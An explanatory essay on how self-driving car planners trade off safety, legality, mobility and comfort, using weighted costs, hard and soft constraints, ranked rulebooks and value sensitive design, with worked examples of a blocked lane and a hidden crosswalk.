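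By the company's figures, Waymo's cars are in one injury crash per 1.4 million miles, which is hard to reconcile with software that would accept a crash every kilometre. The 2021 results therefore do not show that the software in robotaxis now on the road ranks crashing above staying parked.

A good crash record doesn't show how a company weighs everything else, though. The cars might have a well-chosen reward function, or a poor one whose worst plans the safety layer rejects. A layer that blocks collisions would also do little for a cyclist whom the car follows too closely, or for the queue behind a hesitant taxi. The car's behavior in those situations still depends on the ordinary weights. The public mostly learns about a company's priorities after something goes wrong. Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses before the company disclosed that they ranked making way for a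 bus above staying stopped.

The figures that regulators collect don't fill the gap, because each counts only distance and one kind of bad event. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report how many miles their test cars drove per disengagement, which is when the self-driving system switches off or a safety driver takes over. It also required a report on every collision, from which people calculate miles per collision. A safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble lowers miles per disengagement but raises miles per collision. A car could also drive too close to cyclists and hold up a bus for ten minutes without worsening either figure.

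## Weights, limits and rankings: three ways to settle a conflict in software

A delivery van has stopped on a two-lane road, blocking all or most of its lane. A double yellow line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, and the van's driver may be gone for one minute or twenty. A self-driving car behind the van can wait or cross the line. If the van leaves enough of the lane free, the car can also squeeze past without crossing.

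When safety, legality, mobility and comfort conflict, a car's planner may add up weighted penalties for each trajectory, keep to fixed limits, or rank the rules by importance. A company's miles per collision would not reveal which method its car uses. The methods can lead to different choices, and some make it much easier than others for outsiders to find out why the car chose as it did.

### Adding up the costs

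In symbols, the cost function that Gerdes and Thornton give for following a line and steering smoothly is

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j + 1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's sideways distance from the line at moment i, δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j, and C₁ and C₂ are the weights.

This formula gives a penalty of zero both to driving into the van and to stopping behind it, because the car neither leaves its line nor turns its wheels. The designer therefore has to add penalties for collisions, for crossing the double yellow line and for delay. Suppose going around the van takes the car 3 metres from its line at four of the moments the planner checks, and changes the steering angle by 20 degrees in total. With C₁ at 1 and C₂ at 0.5, the penalty is 4 × 9 + 0.5 × 20 = 46. If crossing the double yellow line adds 54, for a total of 100, and each second of delay adds 2, the car should wait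 if the van will leave within 50 seconds and otherwise go around.

But planners often look only a few seconds ahead. The research planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead three seconds. Over three seconds, the penalty is 6 for waiting behind the van and 100 for going around it, so the car waits. The penalties are the same at the next calculation, and the car may still be waiting when the van's driver comes back. To prevent this, the designer can make the penalty for delay grow with the time already spent waiting, or have the planner estimate how long the van will stay.

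Gerdes and Thornton liken cost functions to act consequentialism, the ethical view that the right act in each situation is the one with the best outcome, because the car recalculates its costs as situations change. Cost functions can therefore raise the same problems as consequentialism. Gerdes and Thornton borrow Goodall's example of a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Such a policy would discourage people from wearing helmets. A car that estimated injuries could have a similar effect in ordinary traffic if it passed closer to cyclists with helmets than to cyclists without.

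Very large weights cause a different problem, which Gerdes and Thornton compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. When the penalty is huge, even a tiny probability can determine the choice. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of a billion points, and the sensors can never rule out a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an unseen oncoming car. Crossing the line then adds an expected penalty of 1,000 points, and the car should wait for up to nine minutes beside a lane that looks empty. But another driver may hit the car from behind while it waits. If that risk is also about one in a million, the two huge terms cancel out, and the choice depends on a difference between the two probabilities that is too small to measure.

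### Limits the car may not break

Deontological ethics judges acts by whether they comply with duties, whatever the outcome. Gerdes and Thornton see hard constraints as its counterpart. Engineers can also write traffic laws as hard constraints, so a double yellow line becomes a boundary on the car's position. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, gives the example of writing a safe following distance as the inequality d ≥ d_min.

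A hard constraint against crossing the line leaves the car stuck behind the van, as in Gerdes and Thornton's simulations. Gerdes and Thornton accept that stopping may still be safest for that car alone.

One remedy is to write the exception into the limit. A reader commenting on New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* quoted Australia's 2014 road rules, which let a driver cross two continuous lines to avoid an obstruction. The driver must have a clear view of approaching traffic, and crossing must be safe, necessary and reasonable. A planner could drop the limit when those conditions hold. But Halder and colleagues point out that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is laborious and often impractical.

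A more general remedy is the soft constraint. The planner replaces "distance over the line ≤ 0" with "distance over the line ≤ s", where s, called a slack variable, can't be negative and carries a penalty. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid of the two ethical theories. The car fulfills its duties until they conflict, then compares the penalties for violating them.

Making the line a soft limit gets the car past the van only if the planner also penalizes standing still, and does so more heavily than crossing. Stopping behind the van breaks no limit, so a planner that allowed crossing only when every option broke some limit would leave the car stuck.

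Gerdes and Thornton would set a low penalty for crossing the line in a passing zone. Where passing is illegal, they advise against lowering the penalty, however much time the car is losing, because it may be unable to see oncoming traffic in time. The car can use the shoulder if that is safe, either at speed to keep traffic moving or only after stopping and finding no other way forward. Under the stricter rule that Gerdes later described to Stanford HAI, the car would normally wait behind the van.

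The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the car gains 10 points for extra clearance per metre it moves over the line, and let s be the distance over the line in metres. With a penalty of 100s², the net cost is 100s² − 10s, which is lowest at s = 0.05, so the car drives 5 centimetres over the line. With a smaller gain per metre, it would cross by less, but it would still cross. With a penalty of 100s, the net cost is 90s, which is lowest at zero, so the car stays in its lane until the gain exceeds 100 points per metre.

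In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, mostly from the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, chose squared penalties because squaring made the calculation more reliable. They acknowledge that it also leaves small violations almost unpenalized, even for safety rules.

The mathematical form of a rule doesn't reveal the ethical reason behind it. An engineer may make the double yellow line a hard constraint for a consequentialist reason, believing that firm rules prevent more crashes. Another may add a penalty for crossing it because he or she believes breaking the law is wrong in itself.

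### Experiments with a real car

*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018), a Stanford doctoral thesis, reports experiments in which an automated vehicle drove down an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. According to New Atlas, the Stanford team demonstrated three options for an obstacle that takes up half the lane. If the line is a strict constraint, the car stops completely. Otherwise, it can cross the line as little as possible and pass close to the obstacle, which Thornton called "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat", or, if it is safe, move well into the other lane and leave plenty of room.

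The close pass breaks the law less only if the severity of the violation depends on how far the car crosses the line. If crossing by 20 centimetres is as illegal as crossing by two metres, the close pass frightens the passenger for no legal benefit. The designer has to decide how to measure a violation before choosing a weight for it.

Thornton uses virtue ethics, which asks how someone of good character would act, to help choose the weights on path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton had earlier suggested that a taxi might give more weight to comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and that an ambulance might keep further from pedestrians to honour the medical duty to do no harm. A vehicle's role is a sensible reason to give it different weights from another vehicle, but it doesn't determine whether the taxi's weight on comfort should be 2 or 5.

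### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for its cars. In this method, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. Rules can cover comfort and journey length as well as traffic laws.

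They recommend measuring how badly the car breaks a rule, not just whether it does. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and the car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds. A yes-or-no measure gives a violation of 1, the same as for driving at 90 km/h all day. Counting the seconds above the limit gives 10. Multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed, 5 km/h, gives 50, and this score falls if the car speeds for less time or by a smaller amount.

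A rulebook is a set of rules in a partial priority order. One rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or have no defined relation to it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. No trajectory is forbidden outright, so the car can always choose one, even when every option is bad.

Censi and colleagues work through an example similar to the case of the van. An obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can choose among four trajectories. For each rule except length, 1 means the trajectory violates the rule.

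| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane-keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: drive up to the obstacle and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: cross the line by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The first ranking puts blockage at the top and length at the bottom, and leaves lane-keeping and clearance unranked relative to each other. All three ways past the obstacle then beat stopping, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c can't be compared, because b is better on lane-keeping and c on clearance.

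Someone has to decide which rule ranks higher. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues ran both versions in the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, and the planned paths differed in the same way.

The car never waits under either published version, because both put blockage at the top. If the van fills the lane and b is impossible, the car crosses the line. To make it stop instead, a designer would have to rank lane-keeping above blockage. The position of blockage is therefore the most important decision in this example.

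### Collisions that are someone else's fault

Censi and colleagues also split the rule against collisions in two, and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that someone else causes. If a car can't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane and the other lane is empty, it moves into the other lane. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because it would be at fault for a head-on crash.

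In one test, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first collision.

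The researchers created this dilemma by limiting braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car needed 12.9 metres to stop. At 8 m/s² it would have needed less than 6 metres and hit nobody. A more serious concern is that a strict ranking treats any collision that is the car's fault as worse than any collision that isn't. To avoid scraping someone else's mirror, a car programmed this way would accept a severe crash with a driver who had strayed into its lane.

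### A tiny gain in safety against a long delay

That concern applies to strict rankings in general. Suppose safety ranks above mobility, and the planner estimates the risk of a collision at 20 in a hundred million for waiting behind the van and 21 in a hundred million for crossing the line. The car waits, even if the van's driver will be gone for 20 minutes. A billion such waits would prevent ten collisions and take about 38,000 years of people's time, not counting delays to traffic behind the car. Few people would accept that trade, even if they say safety comes first.

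In an abstract example from Halder and colleagues, a strict ranking places a trajectory with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one above a trajectory with 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the higher rule is negligible. Lower rules matter only when higher ones tie exactly, which almost never happens with continuous measures. In a similar trade-off, Motional's annotators departed from a strict ranking and preferred straying slightly over the line to passing dangerously close.

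One reply is to stop counting risk below a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule's risk with its excess:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

In the example above, with a threshold of one in a million, crossing and waiting both have an excess of zero, so the car applies the next rule and crosses. If a bend hid oncoming traffic and raised the risk of crossing to five in a million, crossing would have an excess of four in a million and the car would wait.

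The designer must also choose how to turn a range of possible outcomes into a single risk value. Suppose crossing the line goes smoothly 95% of the time, but 5% of the time an oncoming driver has to brake hard, which counts as a violation with a score of 10.

| Measure of risk | Risk of crossing | Acceptable if the threshold is 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.5 | Yes |
| Violation that 90% of outcomes don't exceed | 0 | Yes |
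| Average over the worst 10% of outcomes | 5 | No |
| Worst outcome | 10 | No |

A regulator who specified the threshold but not the measure would leave the decision about the van to the manufacturer.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a method for computing the best policy under such thresholds and tests it on a simulated highway merge. At each level of the ranking, the algorithm removes the policies that exceed the threshold. If every policy exceeds it, the algorithm keeps those that come closest to meeting it. It can stop at any time and still give a guaranteed limit on how far its policy is from the best one.

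With a threshold, the planner ignores differences in risk below it, so it may not choose the safer of two trajectories even if doing so would add only half a second. Just above the threshold, the original problem returns, because even a tiny excess outweighs any delay. A better design would keep the threshold but also weigh risk below it against delay.

Halder and colleagues instead sort violations into intervals. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h could count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 would be much worse. Their main example is a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third, with 1, 6 and 3 levels of violation. They then combine the levels into one score, with lower scores being better:

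score = 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation

| Trajectory | Collision | Lost progress | Lane violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with slightly more progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This weighted sum behaves exactly like a ranking. The worst possible lane violation adds 3, less than one level of lost progress adds. The worst combination of lane violation and lost progress adds 27, less than a collision adds. Ordinary weights generally can't reproduce a ranking without intervals. Even if a metre over the line counts as much as a million seconds of delay, a one-second delay still outweighs crossing the line by half a micrometre. Most people would consider that an advantage of weights.

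Two almost identical violations can still fall on either side of an interval boundary, and the planner then assigns them different levels. Using more intervals makes each step between levels smaller, but it also makes the planner sensitive to trivial differences again.

Designers can also give two rules equal rank and combine them, which Censi and colleagues allow. Suppose a car that stays in its lane would pass the van with half a metre to spare, and the clearance rule asks for a metre and a half. If the car moves x metres over the line, the shortfall in clearance is 1 − x. With clearance ranked first, the car crosses by a full metre. With lane-keeping first, it doesn't cross at all. With equal ranks, the planner could minimise

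(1 − x)² + c × x²

which is lowest at x = 1 / (1 + c). If c is 1, the car crosses by half a metre, and if c is 3, by a quarter of a metre. These compromises are often more reasonable than either extreme. They bring weights back, but only between rules that someone has judged to be about equally important.

### Learning from ordered objectives

Rankings can also guide software that learns to drive by trial and error. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives separate and in order instead of adding them into a single reward. Safety, meaning no collisions and no driving off the road, ranks above risk (mainly keeping clear of others), lane-keeping, progress and comfort.

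The network takes in camera and lidar data and forecasts each objective separately. For every action, such as a target speed combined with a position in the lane, it estimates the whole range of future rewards rather than just the average. The software compares the actions on safety and removes any that are clearly worse than another. It then does the same with the remaining actions for risk and for each lower-ranked objective in turn. If more than one action is left, it picks one at random.

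Strict ranking could leave the car standing still for a negligible gain in clearance, especially since the forecasts are noisy. The planner therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective if their scores differ by less than a set tolerance.

The tests of the method used simulated junctions without traffic lights, with layouts not used in training. The table compares the method with the same kind of learner trained on a weighted sum. In each cell, the first figure is the share of drives that reached the goal and the second is the share that ended in a collision.

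| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Weighted sum | Ranking used only to choose actions | Ranking used in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.7% / 24.8% | 81.6% / 13.6% | 81.6% / 17.5% |
| 75% | 51.3% / 47.2% | 64.6% / 27.7% | 67.9% / 31.4% |
| 100% | 43.4% / 53.8% | 61.2% / 33.5% | 63.7% / 35.3% |

Both ranked versions did much better than the weighted sum. Extra network capacity doesn't explain the gain, because a weighted-sum learner with as many outputs reached the goal in only 49.8% of drives in the heaviest traffic. Keeping the objectives separate wasn't enough on its own, since a version that averaged the separate forecasts did worse than the ordinary weighted sum at every traffic level. However, the researchers compared the ranking with only one set of weights, and better weights might narrow the gap.

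Abouelazm and colleagues consider the version in the last column their best because it reached the goal at least as often as any other version with the same ranking. But it collided more often than the version in the previous column, and it had slightly more safety failures at every traffic level even with off-road accidents included. The researchers' ranking puts safety above progress, so by that ranking the version in the previous column should win. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs and may be due to chance, but judging the versions mainly by how often they reached the goal is still inconsistent with the ranking.

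In the heaviest traffic, doubling the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the success rate from 63.7% to 45.5%. The paper doesn't report a test with zero tolerance, so the concern about a stationary car remains plausible but untested. Even the best version collided in more than a third of drives in heavy traffic, far too often for a real road.

### Ten decisions a second

A ranking is useful on the road only if the planner can apply it quickly. The direct way to apply one is to optimize for the top rule, hold that result fixed, then optimize for the next rule, and so on. Halder and colleagues tried this with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated scenarios. The method took 4.9 seconds on average and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Their single-score method took 0.38 seconds.

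Halder and colleagues intend their planner for situations where no trajectory obeys every rule. They want a human operator or an automated checker to approve each deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car makes a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. They have not yet tested the planner on a road.

The Torc Robotics planner described by Hajieghrary and colleagues sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, with safety first, then regulations, comfort and efficiency. Penalties in the top tier are up to 100 million times as large as those in the bottom one. The planner recalculates every 100 milliseconds. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds on a workstation, and the longest, with a time limit in place, took 104.

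The planner gains this speed by solving all four tiers together as a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small breach of safety. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the weights as a bias towards the ranking rather than a guarantee of it. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint. Within the top tier, the planner combines a squared distance to other vehicles with an unsquared distance to the road edge without converting between them, so their relative importance depends partly on the units.

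They tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's recordings and compared it with a replay of the recorded driver. Averaged over 16 safety and regulatory rules, its compliance was almost the same as the driver's. But it kept to the speed limit 2.3 percentage points less often and stayed on the drivable surface 2.1 points less often, mostly in the hardest scenarios. The planner has no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks.

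The planner recalculates at each step and records how far it has relaxed each rule. These records show that it relaxed the route-following rule in about 17% of steps, the collision rule in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. If this planner drove around the van, an engineer could look up afterwards which rules it had relaxed and by how much.

### What an outsider can see and dispute

Published weights let readers calculate how much of one value a designer will trade for another. In the example at the start, crossing the double yellow line carries a penalty of 54 and each second of delay a penalty of 2, so the designer has treated one crossing as equal to 27 seconds of delay. A cyclist or a city council can object to that trade-off, but to predict the car's behavior they also need to know every other term, the units and how far ahead the planner looks. If it looks only three seconds ahead, it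 counts a delay penalty of at most 6, so the car never crosses.

Hard limits are the easiest to check, because one video of the car crossing the limit is enough to prove a breach. A soft limit looks the same until another goal outweighs the penalty for crossing it, so an outsider needs to know the penalty and the goals it competes with.

A ranking is the easiest of the three to argue about, because people can object to "lane-keeping above progress" without knowing any mathematics. Wongpiromsarn also points out that each choice can be traced to comparisons on particular rules. The published rankings disagree when applied to the blocked lane.

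| Ranking | Relevant order | If the van fills the lane and the other lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Censi and colleagues | Blockage above lane-keeping | Cross |
| Halder and colleagues, main example | Progress above lane-keeping | Cross |
| Halder and colleagues, 12-rule tests | Lane-keeping above traffic flow and schedule | Wait |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Lane-keeping above progress | Wait, unless the tolerance treats the two as equal on lane-keeping |

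But much of what decides a case lies outside the ranking. Halder and colleagues' lane rule combines how far the car strays with how long it stays out, using a weight to balance the two. The bounds of their intervals are in their published source code. A company that released only its ranking would reveal none of this. In the learned system, the ranking is public but the forecasts come from a neural network, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the car waited because of the ranking or because it misjudged the gap.

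Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules at nuTonomy and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and consider nearly every other priority open to debate. They think nations should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability after public discussion, and manufacturers should set the rest. Manufacturers could still decide whether the car squeezes past the van or crosses the line, although that choice also affects people who did not buy the car, such as oncoming drivers.

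Outsiders can learn a good deal without access to the code. A city could park a van on a closed road with a double yellow line, vary how far the car can see and how long the van stays, and record when each company's car crosses the line. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that their planner lost about ten percentage points on two rules that measured how closely it followed the recorded driver's path, even though its driving was otherwise about as compliant. A city that scored cars by their resemblance to one human driver might likewise mark a car down for passing the van safely by a different path.

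## Designing for values: the hidden crosswalk

A city can park a van on a closed road to find out what a company's engineers have already decided. Value sensitive design is a method for making such decisions earlier and more openly. Researchers at Stanford University applied it to a crosswalk that a parked vehicle hides from an approaching car. The car has to set its speed before it can detect whether anyone is crossing.

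### Three kinds of investigation

Value-sensitive design dates from the 1990s, according to *About VSD*, a page by the method's developers. It rests on the idea that people who build technology put values into it whether or not they mean to. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

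In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the product affects, what those people value and where their values might conflict. Direct stakeholders use the product, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. At the crosswalk, the passenger is a direct stakeholder, and the pedestrian and the drivers behind the vehicle are indirect ones.

In an empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to learn whether people hold those values and what they do when the values conflict. In a technical investigation, it studies how features of the technology help or hinder each value, and changes the design. Then it tests the new design with the people affected and repeats steps as needed.

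Gammon and colleagues also recommend a values hierarchy, which links each value to a norm and each norm to a design requirement. For the crosswalk, the value might be safety, the norm "do not endanger someone you cannot see", and the requirement "approach slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road". An engineer can read the hierarchy upwards to see what a requirement is for.

Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, illustrate the sequence with a driverless family car that monitors passengers' health. The designers expect the monitor to protect passengers but also make them worry about privacy, so they ask future users how much privacy matters to them. They then write a requirement that the car delete health data after each ride. If users' answers differ, the designers can leave the monitor off until a passenger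 agrees to it. If the answers contradict the designers' expectations, they revise the concept.

### One speed for safety, mobility and comfort

Suppose the parked vehicle leaves 12 metres of clear view, so that the car first sees a pedestrian in its path from 12 metres away. If the car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at a, it needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. Setting that equal to the clear view s gives the highest speed at which it can still stop in time:

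v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s² may approach at about 34 km/h. If the designer limits braking to a comfortable 2 m/s², the car may approach at only about 23 km/h.

| Response time | Braking | Highest approach speed | Time to cover the last 50 m |
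|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 34 km/h | 5.2 s |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 23 km/h | 7.9 s |
| 0.3 s | 1.23 m/s² | 18 km/h | 9.8 s |
| 1 s | 6.5 m/s² | 27 km/h | 6.6 s |

The third row uses the strongest push that volunteers on a moving platform typically rated no worse than "so-so". The last row uses the response time and braking that Graubohm and colleagues assume, and there the electronics' slow response can evidently matter more than strong brakes.

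The choice of speed therefore affects safety, mobility and comfort together. At 23 km/h, the car loses less than three seconds compared with 34 km/h and can stop gently for anyone who appears. If a pedestrian steps out late, it can brake harder, at 5 m/s², and stop within 6 metres. Approaching at 34 km/h and braking only within the comfort limit is dangerous, because the car would still be doing about 27 km/h when it reached the crosswalk. It would also break the law if it failed to yield.

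Driving on real streets is harder than this calculation suggests. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked recreational vehicles at a distance of about a third of a metre in a 30 km/h zone. A car that ignored the hidden spaces took 16.8 seconds. One that prepared for a pedestrian to walk out at 1.6 m/s took 29.1 seconds and slowed to below walking pace beside each vehicle. With sprinting pedestrians and black ice, the trip took 76 seconds.

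Even the middle case protects only some people, since a young child can run at about 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), well above the assumed 1.6 m/s. The braking was also extremely uncomfortable. Leaving more room to the side would remove much of the problem, but oncoming traffic in the simulation prevented this. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that a city could remove the places where pedestrians are hidden from view, or the public could accept that some of these collisions will happen. They also conclude that developers should not make this choice alone.

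### A belief about someone the car can't see

The stopping formula treats every hidden space as if someone were in it. Thornton, whose doctoral research at Stanford also included the obstructed-lane experiments, used a model that accounts for how likely it is that someone is there.

A Markov decision process is a model of choosing step by step. At each step, the car is in some state, takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the car cannot see the whole state. It keeps a belief instead, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates the belief after every observation:

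new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation o if the state is s′. The sum runs over all the states the car might have been in.

Suppose the car gives a 50% chance that someone is crossing, and its detector reports nobody. If the parked vehicle hides most of the crosswalk, the detector might miss a pedestrian 70% of the time. Assuming that it never raises a false alarm and that nobody has stepped out or left since the last observation, the new belief is

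0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

With a clear view and a miss rate of 5%, the same report would lower the belief to about 0.05, because seeing no one is evidence that the crosswalk is empty only if the car could have seen someone there.

Thornton (2018) describes an early version of the model in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*. The state consists of the car's speed, its distance along the road and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The car's observations are how much of the road ahead is hidden and whether it detects a pedestrian. It chooses a speed from 0% to 100% of the speed it would otherwise drive, in steps of 10%.

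The car gets 100 points for reaching the end of its path. It loses 50 for moving while someone is crossing, and 5 for exceeding 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) when it can't see a pedestrian crossing. If the 50-point penalty applies at each step, the car loses more points by moving for three steps while someone is crossing than it gets for arriving. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the collision penalty, but the published list has no separate collision penalty, and the penalty for failing to yield is only ten times the speeding penalty. These numbers illustrate Roff's argument that design choices in models like this one matter far more morally than trolley problems do.

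The software chooses actions with a shortcut called QMDP, which calculates how good each action would be if the true state were known, then averages the results over the possible states, weighted by their estimated probabilities. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the method gives no value to moving for a better view. Thornton considers the shortcut suitable because the car's actions don't gather information. That premise is doubtful at a hidden crosswalk, where a careful driver edges forward to see.

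Thornton simulated a road modelled on one at Stanford and compared the belief-based car with two others. One had the pedestrian's exact position, and the other slowed in proportion to how much of the road was hidden from it.

| Speed control | Pedestrian hidden by the parked vehicle | Pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Stops for the pedestrian | Stops for the pedestrian |
| Slower when more is hidden | Slows, speeds up again and narrowly misses the pedestrian | Stops for the pedestrian |
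| Belief-based | Slows to about 2 m/s and gets stuck behind the parked vehicle | Barely gets around the parked vehicle, then stops |

Thornton judged the belief-based car too conservative. One cause was that the steering software planned less far ahead at low speeds, and at 2 m/s it could no longer plan a path around the parked vehicle. The observation model, which Thornton singled out for improvement, probably contributed too. When the crosswalk was empty, it treated detecting someone and detecting nobody as equally likely, so detecting nobody lowered the car's estimated probability of a pedestrian by less than it should have. An engineer who saw only that the car got stuck might have lowered the penalty for not yielding, putting pedestrians at risk to compensate for a poor sensor model.

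### From the first version to the second

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, named safety, legality and mobility as values that human drivers balance, and expected the public to judge automated cars by similar values. They tested the first version of the speed control in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course, where the car adjusted its acceleration according to the estimated probability that someone was crossing. Such a test can show that the calculation runs fast enough to control a moving car, but it takes an empirical investigation to find out whether pedestrians and passengers accept the car's behavior.

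Thornton completed two iterations of the method in the doctoral thesis. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) describe the thesis model, apparently the later version, in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* and compare it with a simpler controller of their own. They identify the stakeholders as the car's occupants, pedestrians and other vehicles in traffic. The table shows how each version serves each value.

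| Value | Thornton's early model | Model from the thesis | Kapania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Penalty for speed when no pedestrian is visible | Reward for stopping when someone is in the crosswalk | Avoid a collision whenever the pedestrian steps out |
| Legality | Penalty for not yielding | Reward for stopping when someone is in the crosswalk | Be able to follow every US state's law on stopping or yielding |
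| Mobility | Reward for finishing the path | Reward for speed when nobody is crossing | Keep to the speed of traffic, and yield only once someone starts to cross |
| Comfort | None | Reward for avoiding abrupt changes in acceleration | Normally brake and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² |

The later model mainly adds comfort. Avoiding abrupt changes in acceleration requires a record of the car's last acceleration, so the model includes that in the state. The state also includes the pedestrian's posture, which can be distracted, walking or stopped. The car should respond differently to a person looking at a phone than to a person who has stopped at the kerb, even if both are standing in the same place.

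Kapania and colleagues' controller switches between driving normally, yielding gently, braking hard and speeding up to clear the crosswalk, without maintaining a belief about the pedestrian. It and the thesis model were each run in 750 simulated crossings, and both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. The thesis model slowed even for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, because they might still have stepped out. The controller kept going in those cases, so its average speed was higher.

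This comparison favours the new controller in two ways. Kapania and colleagues fixed the pedestrian's posture as "stopped", which removed the information the thesis model could have used to tell who was likely to cross. They also required their controller to wait until someone starts crossing before yielding, then counted slowing earlier as a loss of efficiency, though a pedestrian who wants the car to stop first might count it as a benefit. Their controller also needs to know where the pedestrian is, so it doesn't solve the problem of the hidden crosswalk.

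The rule for speeding up is also worrying, because it treats a preferred stopping place as the last possible one. The controller aims to stop at a line 5 metres before the crosswalk, and if it can't stop by that line, it accelerates. But the simulated car drove at 4.5 m/s and could brake at 9 m/s², so it needed about 1.1 metres to stop. It could have overrun the line and still stopped well short of the pedestrian.

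They also tested the controller in a Hyundai on a two-lane road near the Berkeley campus, using a simulated pedestrian. In one of six trials, the pedestrian stepped out four seconds ahead of the car, which yielded, braking at a comfortable 2 m/s². With a gap of 2.5 seconds, the car braked at 5 m/s² and overran its line by nearly 2.5 metres, but stayed short of the crosswalk. With a one-second gap, it sped up and drove through. Because the pedestrian was simulated, the trials measured only the passengers' comfort.

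### Sixteen people and a crosswalk

In 2016, NHTSA asked developers to explain how they had handled conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and professional bodies replied that they had no engineering method for doing so, and the agency dropped the request a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues, including Thornton and Gerdes, tried to supply such a method in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (2020). They found value sensitive design too open-ended for engineers who need an efficient, repeatable procedure, so they added a fixed series of short exercises.

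The researchers tried the procedure in seven workshops and then studied an eighth, which had 16 participants, mostly engineers, from companies affiliated with Stanford's automotive research centre. They put colleagues in different groups so that nobody would fall into a familiar role.

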